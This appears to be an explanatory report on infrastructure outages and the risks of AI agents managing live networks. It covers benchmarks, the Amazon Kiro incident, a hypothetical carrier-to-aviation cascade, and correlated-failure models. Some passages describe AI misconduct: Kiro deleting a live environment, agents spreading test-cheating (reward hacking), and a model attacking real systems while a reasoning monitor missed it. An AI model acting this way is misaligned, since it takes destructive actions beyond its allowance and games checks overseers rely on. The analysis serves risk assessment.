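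The inspector general previously investigated a similar failure from November 2009, when a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor delayed more than 800 flights. A system meant to warn engineers about overloaded routers had failed, according to an FAA report cited by the Journal. CBS News' *Before air travel meltdown, federal transportation officials received years of questions* reports that the inspector general found the FAA had not supervised the company adequately. In September 2026, two months before the ground stop, the inspector general warned that upgrading too quickly could also cause disruptions.

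The investigators may also look at how much confidence the FAA should have placed in the 68 successful installations. According to Jalopnik, Bedford said that because of those installations, the work at El Dorado had not seemed especially risky. Rogers had drawn a similar conclusion from five trouble-free phases before its 2022 outage.

A run of 68 installations without a flood gives only limited reassurance about the rest. If one installation in 100 caused a flood, 68 in a row would still go well about half the time, but the more than 3,600 conversions that the FAA plans would cause about 36 floods. Installations at sites with working fiber are also little evidence of what happens at sites with faulty fiber. Problems may also take time to appear, as the Amarillo device had seemed successful for three weeks.

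### Backups that failed with the main system, or never started

The British backup failed because it was identical to the main system. In the American case, the backup copper line at El Dorado worked and let the flood into the network. Controllers at the regional centers then had trouble at times with both their main and backup lines, which ran over the same overloaded network.

In the spring of 2025, the main line carrying radar data to the controllers in Philadelphia who handle flights into Newark airport, near New York City, failed. The backup line "did not kick in like it was designed to do", an FAA official told senators, according to Claims Journal. For 90 seconds, the controllers had no radar or radio contact with aircraft heading for Newark.

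The FAA had moved control of Newark's airspace from New York to Philadelphia the previous summer. Duffy said nobody had tested and strengthened the lines for the move, and that outages in October and November had given some warning. The FAA has since added a third line, which makes a total failure less likely if it doesn't share a weakness with the other two and someone regularly checks that it takes over when they fail.

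### Why stopping flights was safer than carrying on

The failures in 2023 and 2026 cost a great deal of money, but no aircraft crashed. Holding aircraft on the ground gives controllers more time for those in the air. When the British system lost most of its data, staff used their remaining capacity to keep track of flights already under way. In the United States, controllers used the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked. The FAA's network trouble did not affect the collision-avoidance equipment on aircraft, which communicates directly with other aircraft.

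Phone networks have no equally safe way to stop. When AT&T's protect mode shut down its mobile network in 2024, it also blocked calls to 911.

Holding aircraft on the ground still harms people. In Britain, some stranded passengers could not reach the medication in their suitcases, and a disabled woman had not fully recovered months after a long wait at an airport in Portugal. One airline representative told the British panel, "Safety cannot be an excuse for inefficiency." Many of the panel's 34 recommendations concern faster repairs and better treatment of passengers, rather than changing the principle of restricting flights.

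A ground stop also does not help aircraft already in flight, such as those approaching Newark during the 90 seconds without radar or radio. In November 2026, Bedford said, "No facilities went dark," as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How one router flooding the FAA’s network*. The FAA does not appear to have published how many radio frequencies and radar feeds stayed reliable, so it is hard to know how close controllers came to losing contact with those 3,500 aircraft.

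## 2025 and 2026: AI agents with authority over live networks

No public evidence connects an AI agent to any of the outages described so far. Since 2025, however, some operators have let agents change live networks. Most of the evidence on how well agents do this work comes from laboratory tests, in which they often failed.

### What operators let agents do

Some agents can only read logs, while others can change a router's settings without anyone's approval. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's authority by the tools it has for reading the network, the tools it has for changing it, and the gates it cannot bypass, which may be an engineer's approval or an automatic check.

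Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian is a live system for the radio access network, the masts and radio equipment that phones connect to. It includes the agents mentioned earlier that forecast crowds and adjust the network to handle them. When Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced the project in March 2025, they said the system would either recommend corrections or carry them out autonomously. It is unclear from this description which corrections need an engineer's approval.

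Verizon has a nationwide controller for its radio network, and Telstra in Australia has tested automatic repair. It is unclear from these descriptions who approves changes. A radio controller may be conventional software that works within fixed limits, like Google's B4, and a "self-repairing" network may still need an engineer to approve each repair.

Large internet companies use language models in their own networks too. ByteDance has one that helps engineers diagnose faults through dialogue, and Alibaba has one that locates failures. Meta's Confucius uses several agents to help manage the company's network. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) cites all three as examples of an industry practice in which agents assist people, who stay involved.

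That caution matches the evidence, which Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less complete for agents that change configurations.

### The operators' case

Operators hope that agents will repair faults faster and make fewer mistakes than people. Rogers needed 14 hours to find the cause of its 2022 outage, and AT&T's 2024 outage began with a faulty configuration that nobody had reviewed. An agent doesn't get tired or skip a review because it is late, and it can search thousands of log entries before an engineer reaches the site.

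Boris Tane argues that AI agents should respond to every alarm first and wake a person only for a new kind of problem. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a post on the software-failure blog Surfing Complexity, quotes him but warns that agents add complexity, which can make a failure worse.

Responding faster would not have solved every problem at Rogers, because an agent would have lost its connection to the routers just as the engineers did. Most claims about how much time agents save come from operators and their suppliers, who rarely publish how often an agent made a fault worse.

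### Setting up a network from scratch

Independent tests give a less favorable picture. Twabi, Ding and Kondo (2026), in *NetAgentBench*, gave four models small simulated networks and a list of properties that each finished network had to have, such as a working path between two routers. The agents could run any command, look at the result and try again, for up to 100 turns or 30 minutes. There were five tasks at three levels of difficulty:

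- Basic: set up RIP, a simple routing protocol, on four routers.
- Intermediate: set up OSPF, the more complex protocol that Rogers used internally, on five routers, and repair a faulty OSPF connection.
- Expert: connect a company to two internet providers through BGP, and repair a faulty route filter.

| Model | Runs that met every requirement | Runs with a "meltdown" | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
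| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 38.7% | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30b | 12.0% | 29.3% | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.3 | 6.7% | 21.3% | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5.3% | 24.0% | 6.3 |

GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of its runs on the basic task, but in only 13.3% at the intermediate level and 16.7% at the expert level. OSPF was hard because each step depends on the one before. Routers need correct addresses before they can join the right area, and they must be in the right area before they can connect to their neighbors. An early mistake therefore disrupted every later step, and agents sometimes made things worse while trying to correct it.

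Twabi and colleagues count a run as a meltdown if it shows any of five signs:

- The agent repeats the same command at least four times in a row.
- At least three of five consecutive commands are destructive.
- The agent spends more than 25 turns with almost nothing achieved.
- It runs ten diagnostic commands in a row without changing anything.
- It submits a very poor result as finished.

The meltdown rate therefore does not measure damage. An agent that gives up early or keeps checking the same router wastes time but does not change the network. Llama-3.3 had the lowest rate mainly because it usually stopped after a few turns. GPT-5's meltdowns are more worrying because destructive commands accounted for much of its high rate. It was the most successful model, but it also attempted more, which gave it more chances to do harm.

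The paper describes 25 repeats of each task, which would make 125 runs per model, but it reports only 75 per model. GPT-5's percentages are consistent with 15 repeats of each task. With so few runs, the small gap between the two weakest models does not show that one is better than the other, as the paper's own statistics confirm.

The benchmark also runs an agent's commands a second time to check whether the network still works, because commands that are safe on an unused router can disrupt a live one. For example, an agent may set up OSPF by first silencing all of a router's links and then reactivating the one it needs. On a working router, the same commands briefly silence a link that is in use. If the neighboring router misses enough hello messages in that time, it drops the connection, much as ARPANET's routers did in 1980.

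### Repairs that break something else

Protogeros and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested repair in much larger networks. To build their benchmark, Cornetto, they took the layouts of real networks with 20 to 754 routers, wrote working configurations for them and inserted faults. Its 231 problems have up to eight faults each. On average, the faults changed 0.44% of the configuration's lines but about 7% of the network's required behavior. In the worst case, they changed half of the required behavior.

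A program then calculates how traffic would flow after the model's repair and checks it against a list of requirements taken from the original, working network. A requirement might be that one router can reach a certain prefix, or that another cannot. Let *F* be the number of broken requirements that the model fixed, *U* the number it left broken, and *R* the number that had worked until the model broke them. The two scores are:

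fix score = *F*/(*F* + *U* + *R*)

regression rate = *R*/(*F* + *U* + *R*)

Suppose a network has 12,700 requirements and 1,500 of them are broken, about the average in Cornetto. A model fixes 1,000 of these but breaks 100 others. Its fix score is 1,000/1,600, or 62.5%, and its regression rate is 100/1,600, or about 6%. The repair has broken less than 1% of the requirements that were working before, but the people who depended on those 100 paths now have a new outage.

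Protogeros and colleagues gave nine models all the information at once and took their first answer. Two months later, in June 2026, some of the same researchers tested agents on the same problems. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, let four models open individual files and edit a working copy over up to 30 steps. In some runs, two of the models could also use the checking program before submitting a repair. These are some of the results from both studies:

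| Model and method | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, one answer | 45.4% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.2, one answer | 57.8% | 8.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, one answer | 44.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, one answer | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, agent without checker | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, agent with checker | 40.8% | 1.3% |

Working in steps helped GPT-5 mini fix more and break less. Adding the checker reduced the damage further, but the agent also fixed less, apparently because it became more cautious. With the checker, GPT-5 mini broke a much smaller share of requirements than the larger GPT-5.2 did without one. This setup cost only about five cents per problem, so the
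 checker need not be omitted to save money.

Neither study reports what share of repairs broke at least one thing, but the averages limit the possible range. GPT-5.2's regression rate averaged 8.6%, and no single repair can have a rate above 100%, so at least 8.6% of its repairs broke something. The share could be as high as 74.5%, since only 25.5% of its repairs fixed everything without causing new faults. For GPT-5 mini with the checker, the lower limit is 1.3%.

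GPT-5.2 completely solved about 59 of the 231 problems, compared with about 53 for GPT-5.1, but its regression rate was higher. Claude 4.5 Opus fixed less than either and also broke less. Both studies predate the models released in the second half of 2026. Agents improved quickly at other software work that year, so the scores probably understate what the best ones can now do. The newest models may not break less, however, and GPT-5.2's higher regression rate is a reason to measure this.

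The tests were easier than real work in that the checker used a complete list of what the network should do, which operators rarely have. It also tested the network in a single state, with no further equipment failures.

More importantly for cascades, the checker calculates where traffic goes but not whether the equipment can handle it. Asadli and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis cannot diagnose temporary or performance-related faults. A repair could pass every check and still send too much traffic to one group of servers, as the switchover before Microsoft's outage did. So although the studies measure how often an agent makes the first mistake, they provide little evidence about how far it would spread.

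### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, one of Amazon's cloud services was down for about 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes to it. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to the newspaper, Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally have required.

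Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, not AI error". It said that Kiro asks for permission by default, but that the engineer involved had broader access than expected. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand, and called the involvement of AI a coincidence. It also said that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one region. Afterwards, Amazon began requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems.

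The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. The permissions allowed Kiro to delete the service, and Kiro chose to do so. An engineer with the same access could have done the same, but most would probably hesitate to delete a live service to fix it. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage, but the agent's choice still matters because people give software broad access partly on the assumption that it will use that access sensibly.

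Amazon has not published a detailed technical report, so outsiders cannot fully check either account. Neither suggests a cascade. One service failed in one region, and the damage was far smaller than in October 2025, when two pieces of conventional software emptied the DynamoDB record.

The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool at Amazon, but the company denied that this outage had affected its cloud business. Anonymous stories that blame AI for outages at Sprint, BT and other phone companies have even less support, and no operator or regulator appears to have confirmed any of them. Sprint merged into T-Mobile in 2020, before anyone used agents of this kind to run networks.

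### Six days in November 2026

Suspicion of AI grew in November 2026, when well-known organizations had one outage after another. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, listed nine between November 12 and 17. For seven of them, the organizations or officials gave at least a brief explanation:

| Date | Organization | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft | Software defect, extra traffic and reduced capacity |
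| November 13 | FAA | Network equipment that flooded older equipment with messages |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in hardware systems at its own sites |
| November 16 | United Airlines | Unspecified technology problem |
| November 17 | NSA | Routine maintenance, which included security patches |
| November 17 | Apple | Faulty internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | Unspecified technical issue |

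The other two were the software company Workday and the AI company Anthropic. Free Press Journal's *Tech Outages* also reports a failure in Amazon's Northern Virginia region.

US officials said the outages were unrelated. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also national security adviser, said there was "zero evidence" of a connection, according to *America’s week of cascading tech outages & blackout rumours* in Financial Express. Rubio spoke before Microsoft had published its final report and before the inspector general had begun to examine the FAA's ground stop, and his statement was not the result of an inquiry. No agency appears to have published an investigation of the outages as a group.

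Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing to the outages. His suggestion conflicts with Microsoft's denial that agents were involved and with the FAA's account of its own outage. The other organizations, in their shorter explanations, didn't say who or what wrote the faulty software.

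### How unusual the week was

The tracking site Downdetector received 6.4 million reports from the United States in the seven days to November 17, four times the usual 1.6 million, according to Gioino (2026) in *The whole internet screams at once*. Microsoft's outage produced nearly 3.9 million of them. The remaining 2.5 million or so were still well above the usual number.

The number of separate outages was less remarkable. Downdetector calls an outage large if one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day, which happens a little more than once a week on average. There were four that week. If large outages occur independently, at an average of *m* a week, the chance of at least four in a given week is:

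1 − e^(−*m*)(1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6)

This gives 1.9% for an average of 1 and 3.4% for an average of 1.2, so chance alone would produce one or two such weeks a year. In the previous 12 months, Christmas week and a week in June each had more than four. These figures support the view of Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company Ookla, who called the timing "a bit of a coincidence".

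TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026) reports a more alarming conclusion from AI researcher Rohit Krishnan, who found this the worst run of technology outages since August 2013. The article does not explain which outages he counted or how he compared them. His finding could be compatible with Downdetector's, because four large outages in a week may be fairly ordinary while outages as serious as Microsoft's and the FAA's rarely happen a day apart. But until others can check his method, the ranking is weak evidence that anything has changed.

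The longer trend is unclear too. Excluding the pandemic years, outages recorded by Downdetector have fallen in the United States and Britain since about 2022. But a tracker run by the company Control Plane recorded 62 major outages at four large cloud companies from January 2020 to November 10, 2026, 18 of them in 2026, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). That is a rate of about 21 a year in 2026, compared with an average of about seven in the previous six years.

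Downdetector counts complaints about services of every kind, while Control Plane follows four companies and may have recorded recent outages more thoroughly than old ones. Cloud outages may therefore have become more common while outages in general became rarer, but the figures don't establish either trend.

### Did the rush to patch cause it?

Senator Mark Warner suspected that the rush to patch flaws found by AI tools was to blame. A patch changes a working system and can break it. Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt told TechRadar that a few months earlier, security teams would have spent more time testing updates and introduced them gradually. He said they can no longer do this because attackers use the same tools to find the flaws.

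The effect could be large even if most patches work. Suppose an organization installs 100 patches a month and one in 1,000 causes an outage. It will have about one outage every ten months. If it has to install 200 a month, and less testing raises the failure rate to one in 500, it will have about one every two and a half months. These numbers are illustrative, but the two effects multiply, so doubling both the number of patches and the failure rate quadruples the rate of outages.

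The NSA outage is the strongest case. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patches that followed an October alert about the programming language PHP had kept some systems from coming back up, and that this "is what has happened at the NSA today." *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article carried by WFTV, quotes him and adds that AI had helped find the flaws. Hochstein cites a report that bank executives and the NSA gave Congress the same explanation for the outages more generally, but he found reports that explicitly mentioned security patches only for the NSA.

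In a statement quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *Is it AI?*, Microsoft described the July change as a network capacity upgrade, which is not a security patch. The defect's July date alone does not rule out patching, because Ollmann traces the current pressure to patch to April 2026, when an AI model called Mythos showed how many flaws such systems could find.

The FAA's line replacement was not a security patch either. JPMorgan Chase and Apple have not disclosed enough to show whether patching was involved. A "software bug" may have been introduced by a security patch or been present for years.

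Walker writes that AI could also contribute by helping programmers write code faster than their colleagues can review it. This could happen without newly found flaws or agents that act alone. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, told her that organizations were cutting out tests and safeguards to move faster. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb disagreed that AI was responsible and described the outages as a decades-old kind of cascading failure. Both could be right, because a defect in hastily written code can start that same kind of cascade.

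### What evidence would settle it

The organizations involved already have most of the records needed to test the patching theory. For each outage, they would have to publish:

- which change came before it, and whether that change was a security patch
- how the flaw was found, and whether AI played a part
- whether engineers shortened their usual tests or rollout because of the flaw
- whether the outage would have happened without the change

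Warner would be right about any organization whose outage was caused by a rushed patch for an AI-found flaw. If most of the changes were ordinary upgrades made on a normal schedule, his theory would not explain the week's outages as a whole, though it would still apply to the NSA.

Individual cases cannot show whether patching has made outages more common overall. To find out, researchers would need to know how often emergency patches and ordinary changes cause outages, and how both rates have changed since AI began finding more flaws. They could also compare organizations that had to patch PHP quickly with similar ones that did not use it. If the theory is right, the first group should have had more outages in the weeks after the alert.

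Public data are not sufficient for this comparison. Downdetector records outages without identifying their causes, and Gioino notes that no US agency publishes a running count. Downdetector recorded few outages in October, the month of the PHP alert, which counts mildly against the theory. But large organizations may take weeks to install a patch, so the effect could have come later.

In the same week, a security company announced that it had used AI to find a flaw in Java, a programming language that many large companies depend on. On November 18, US authorities urged organizations to install the patch. This provides another test of whether hurried patching causes many outages. If it does, companies that installed the patch within days should have had more outages than those that tested it first.

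## How one AI agent's error could pass from routing to aviation and satellites

Nobody has documented an accident in which an AI agent disrupted a phone network, air traffic and satellites together. Most parts of such an accident have happened separately, and the scenario below combines them into one sequence. It begins at a national carrier, a company whose network handles phone calls, internet traffic and private lines for a country.

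| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A fault appears, and the carrier's AI agent misreads its cause. | Tested | In laboratory networks, agents left many faults in place and broke some working paths. |
| 2. The agent makes a wrong routing change at one site after another, without anyone's approval. | Assumed | Simpler automation has made wrong routing changes, but no carrier appears to have described an agent with this much authority. |
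| 3. The carrier's core network fails. | Observed | Staff at Rogers caused this in 2022 by deleting a filter. |
| 4. Engineers lose remote access to the equipment. | Observed | This happened at Facebook in 2021 and at Rogers in 2022. |
| 5. Lines that the carrier leases to air traffic centers degrade. | Observed, from other causes | A power failure, cut cables and a badly installed device disrupted such lines in 1991, 2025 and 2026. |
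| 6. Satellite operators lose the lines to their ground stations, and with them contact with some satellites. | Assumed | Ground faults have interrupted Starlink and Galileo, but those faults arose in the operators' own systems. |

The main unknowns are whether a carrier would let an AI agent change routing across its whole network without approval, and what the leased lines share with the public network. A leased line is a connection that one customer rents for its own use. Older leased lines used fixed slots on copper networks, which a routing error could not affect. Newer ones are often a reserved share of a packet network, and if they cross the same routers as the carrier's public traffic, they can fail when those routers do.

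In this scenario, air traffic control and the satellites would both lose lines from the same carrier, so most of the damage would be a common-mode failure, in which systems fail from a shared cause rather than bringing each other down. A cascade could still develop inside the carrier, for example if millions of phones tried to reconnect at once, as they did at AT&T in 2024.

### How many sites the error reaches

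Cloudflare took 25 minutes to reverse its route leak in January 2026. If the carrier's staff are equally fast and the agent changes one site every 30 seconds, it will change 50 sites before they stop it. If the agent has to wait 30 minutes after the first site, they will stop it before it changes a second.

If *T* is the time until someone stops the agent, *w* the wait after the first site and *s* the time between later sites, then:

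sites reached = 1 + (*T* − *w*)/*s*

This holds when *T* is at least as long as *w*; otherwise the agent reaches one site. A wait of 20 minutes would give 1 + 5/0.5, or 11 sites.

The wait therefore helps only if people find the fault before the wait ends. Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause of its outage, and in that time even the agent that waited 30 minutes could have changed more than 1,600 sites. The first change might also cut off the engineers' remote access, which would make *T* longer. Some faults also take more than half an hour to appear. The device in Amarillo had been in place for about three weeks when it helped flood the FAA's network in November 2026.

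Counting sites also understates the damage when one change can spread by itself. In 2024, one misconfigured piece of equipment led to AT&T's whole mobile network being disconnected within three minutes, so waiting before changing a second site would have made no difference.

### When the main system and its backup share a cause

An air traffic center or a ground station normally has a backup line. How much the backup helps depends on how often both lines fail for the same reason, and engineers can estimate this with the beta-factor model. A handbook of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes how the model divides a component's failures into two parts. If *Q* is the probability that a component fails and β is the share of its failures that have a common cause, then:

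*Q* = (1 − β)*Q* + β*Q*

The first part consists of failures that affect one component alone. The second consists of failures that disable every component in the group. For a main system and one backup, the probability that both fail is approximately:

β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)²

Suppose each line is down 1% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, β is 0 and both lines are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.1% and the second is about 0.008%. Both lines are then down about 0.11% of the time, or nine and a half hours a year. Almost all of that downtime comes from the shared causes, so reducing each line's unrelated failures would hardly help.

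The model is crude for groups of three or more because it assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group. American nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models for this reason. The NRC still considers the simpler model useful when information about common causes is limited, as it is for AI agents.

Suppose an AI agent manages each of two separate lines, and both agents run on the same model. Even if the lines share no cables or routers, a misleading alarm that fools one agent is likely to fool the other. Nobody appears to have measured β for agents that run networks, so the available figures come from other kinds of work.

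*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of AI agents on retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code, not another AI model, scored the results. In 6,000 tasks with two copies of one small model, the first copy failed 39% of the time and the second 37%. Both failed on 36% of the tasks, compared with about 15% if their failures had been unrelated.

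The second copy worked from the first one's output in that test, so it may have inherited some mistakes. But copies that had no contact failed together nearly as often. When at least one failed, both did in 83% to 85% of cases. Replacing one copy with another company's model reduced this overlap to about 64%.

Suppose two network agents each failed on 1% of their tasks, with an overlap of 83%, meaning that both failed on 83% of the tasks that at least one failed. Both would then fail on about 0.91% of all tasks, so using one as a backup for the other would prevent only about one failure in eleven. With an overlap of 64%, the backup would prevent more than one in five. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for better models, because agents that rarely fail overlap less by chance. Two agents that each fail 38% of the time would have an overlap of about 23% by chance alone.

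Using different models helps, but it does not make their failures independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on the same 17. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. A group of models is therefore less varied than the number of suppliers suggests.

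Conventional programs can also fail together. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a classic experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 programs written independently to one specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly, even when the programs share no code.

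Ghanem and Al-Bander also show why adding more AI reviewers may not help much. If a shared weakness makes every reviewer miss a share *c* of the faults, and each reviewer independently misses a share *q* of the rest, then *k* reviewers together miss:

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*k*

If *c* is 5% and *q* is 20%, one reviewer misses 24% of the faults and three together miss about 6%. Even a hundred reviewers would miss at least 5%.

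In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models vote on which hazard warnings applied to a chemical. On chemicals with several warnings, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the worst failed in 30 of 70, and the majority vote failed once. Voting protected against the worst model but was not clearly better than using the best one alone. The program that counts the votes can also fail, and if it fails 1% of the time, the whole system fails at least that often, however many models vote.

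### How agents differ from scripts

Unlike a script, whose fixed rules engineers can read in advance, an AI agent responds to all the text in its context, which may include its own earlier reasoning and records left by other agents. Two studies from autumn 2026 show how responding to such text can spread or prolong bad behavior.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating among agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Most of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model.

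Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one agent in each network to cheat in every round. Without warnings from honest agents, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. With warnings, it was 12%.

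None of the agents in these networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated in the experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Suppose a carrier's agents read records of one another's repairs, and an automatic test wrongly rejects good repairs. If one agent finds a way around the test and the system records the repair as successful, other agents could copy the method. The carrier would then have lost a check that might have caught a wrong routing change, possibly at many sites.

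Vaid's percentages are weak evidence of how often that would happen. Every task was a coding problem that no agent could pass honestly, and most experiments began with a planted cheat. Making a wrong diagnosis also differs from breaking a rule. The experiments support the idea that agents can jointly weaken a shared safeguard, but not the idea that a routing mistake would spread from agent to agent.

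The second piece of research is Anthropic's September 2026 analysis of incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, disregarded evidence that the systems were real and kept describing its surroundings as simulated.

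Anthropic later showed the outputs from that incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence only about 1% of the time. Adding more hints made the model more likely to mention that the internet might be real, but did not clearly change its actions. It stopped trying to upload harmful software by its original route only when it received an explicit message that the system was live.

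Reminders also became less effective within a few turns. When Anthropic inserted a message about which systems the model was allowed to touch, the model stopped at once in 90% of trials if the message was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if it had taken three more turns since.

An agent in a carrier's network could make a similar mistake if it mistook the live network for a test copy. It could also settle on a wrong diagnosis and treat each new alarm as support for it. People do this too, as Rogers's technicians did in 2022 when they first focused on the wrong routers.

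The incidents are weaker evidence of how often this would happen. The models had instructions to attack a target and ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

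Anthropic's tests of its monitoring software found that a monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably. A carrier that checks an agent by reading its explanations could therefore have a common-mode failure, in which the same error affects both the agent and the check.

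Agents can also cause trouble together when none has made an obvious mistake. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) warn that controllers sharing a network may make decisions that are acceptable separately but conflict. For example, one agent might switch off spare links to save power just as another plans to move traffic onto them. Ordinary programs can conflict too, as two of Amazon's did in October 2025.

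### Where the scenario could stop

The error might never spread beyond the carrier, because other carriers run their own networks and the agent has no authority over them. When Rogers failed, its competitors Bell and Telus kept working. An air traffic center that leases its main line from one carrier and its backup from another could lose one and keep the other, as long as the two lines do not share cables or routers.

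Separate ownership gives less protection when one network accepts routes from another, as Optus did from Singtel before its 2023 outage. Two carriers could also fail together because their agents run on the same AI model, but only if the agents faced much the same situation at about the same time. This might happen if both carriers installed the same urgent router update, though most faults are local.

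Differences in equipment can also stop an error from spreading. A command written for one manufacturer's routers may do nothing on another's, and some calls got through during AT&T's 1990 outage because they used an older signaling system. An AI agent weakens this protection somewhat because it can write valid commands for several kinds of router and repeat a wrong decision on all of them.

Aviation has the best-tested fallback. Controllers can stop departures, as they did in November 2026. The scenario would therefore be much more likely to cause long delays than crashes, although suddenly losing both radar and radio would still endanger aircraft on approach.

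Manual procedures also need people who know them. In May 2026, two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, published a report on large digital failures. The report warns that people are losing the skills to work without digital systems and that offline alternatives are disappearing, according to Compare the Cloud's *Solar storms to submarine cables*.

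Satellites can go longer than aircraft without contact with the ground because they stay in orbit without it. Navigation satellites also keep broadcasting, although their data slowly becomes less accurate without updates. A satellite internet service would lose capacity near the disconnected ground stations, but it might be able to use stations in other countries. The CRASH Clock's estimate of 2.5 days until a possible collision assumes that every satellite stops maneuvering, but one carrier's failure would affect only operators that depend on its lines and have no other way to reach their satellites.

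These protections help less the longer an outage lasts. Backup batteries run down, local clocks drift and satellite positions become harder to predict. A two-hour outage would probably affect mainly phone and internet service, but one lasting several days could test all these protections at once.

### National risk assessments and exercises

No published national risk assessment or exercise appears to model this scenario from beginning to end. Several cover parts of it.

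The closest official match to this scenario is a new risk called "digital resilience failure" in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). It is based on lessons from the worldwide computer outage of July 2024. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused that outage, so this risk, like the scenario, can begin with an accidental software change. The guide lists the loss of space services separately, and discusses AI mainly as a tool that makes cyberattacks faster and easier.

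Earlier British assessments describe similar outcomes with different causes. The Cabinet Office's *Simultaneous loss of all fixed and mobile forms of communication* describes a failure that might follow severe weather. Its *Disruption of space-based services* describes how debris hitting a satellite could disrupt communications, transport and emergency services.

The Cabinet Office's *Total loss of transatlantic telecommunications cables* assumes that the internet would begin recovering within hours as operators reconfigure their networks. That is reasonable when cables are broken and the control plane still works. It would not hold in this scenario, because a bad routing change puts the fault in the control plane itself, which engineers may be unable to reach.

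The UN agencies' report is also about accidents, and describes a "digital pandemic" in which essential digital systems fail on a large and escalating scale. According to The Star's *UN warns of cascading failures in 'digital pandemic' scenario* (2026), the agencies concluded that countries are not ready for widespread satellite failures, power cuts or broken undersea cables. They want governments to map how sectors depend on one another and to treat unintentional digital failures as a main category of risk.

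Exercises that involve AI have mostly concerned attacks. In one by the US research institute RAND, participants had to respond to a cyberattack that a rogue AI agent might have launched. Many thought current capabilities would be insufficient, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential*. An exercise by the research organization MITRE brought together about 200 people from communications, power, rail and other sectors, but its subject was a long cyber conflict, according to SANS's *SEC536*.

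GovEvents' *Operational Resilience Series*, an online exercise in June 2026, came closer to an ordinary failure. Its listed aims were to find weak points in work that relies on AI and to test what organizations can keep running when AI services are disrupted. That is still a different problem, because the agent in the scenario keeps changing the network rather than stopping and leaving it as it was.

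To run an exercise based on the scenario, planners would need information that carriers rarely publish: which air traffic centers and ground stations lease lines from the same carrier, which routers those lines cross, and whether the backup lines cross the same routers. They would also need to know what each AI agent may change without approval. With this information, they could replace the table's assumptions about authority and shared lines with facts, even before running a test.

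## Engineering that keeps a fault from spreading, and the rules that require it

Most of the large outages since 2021 began when a person or a program changed a working network. Operators can check a change before they make it, limit how fast it spreads, contain the damage and prepare for the repair. No single measure would have prevented all of these outages, and some protective measures have caused outages themselves.

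### Checking a change before it goes live

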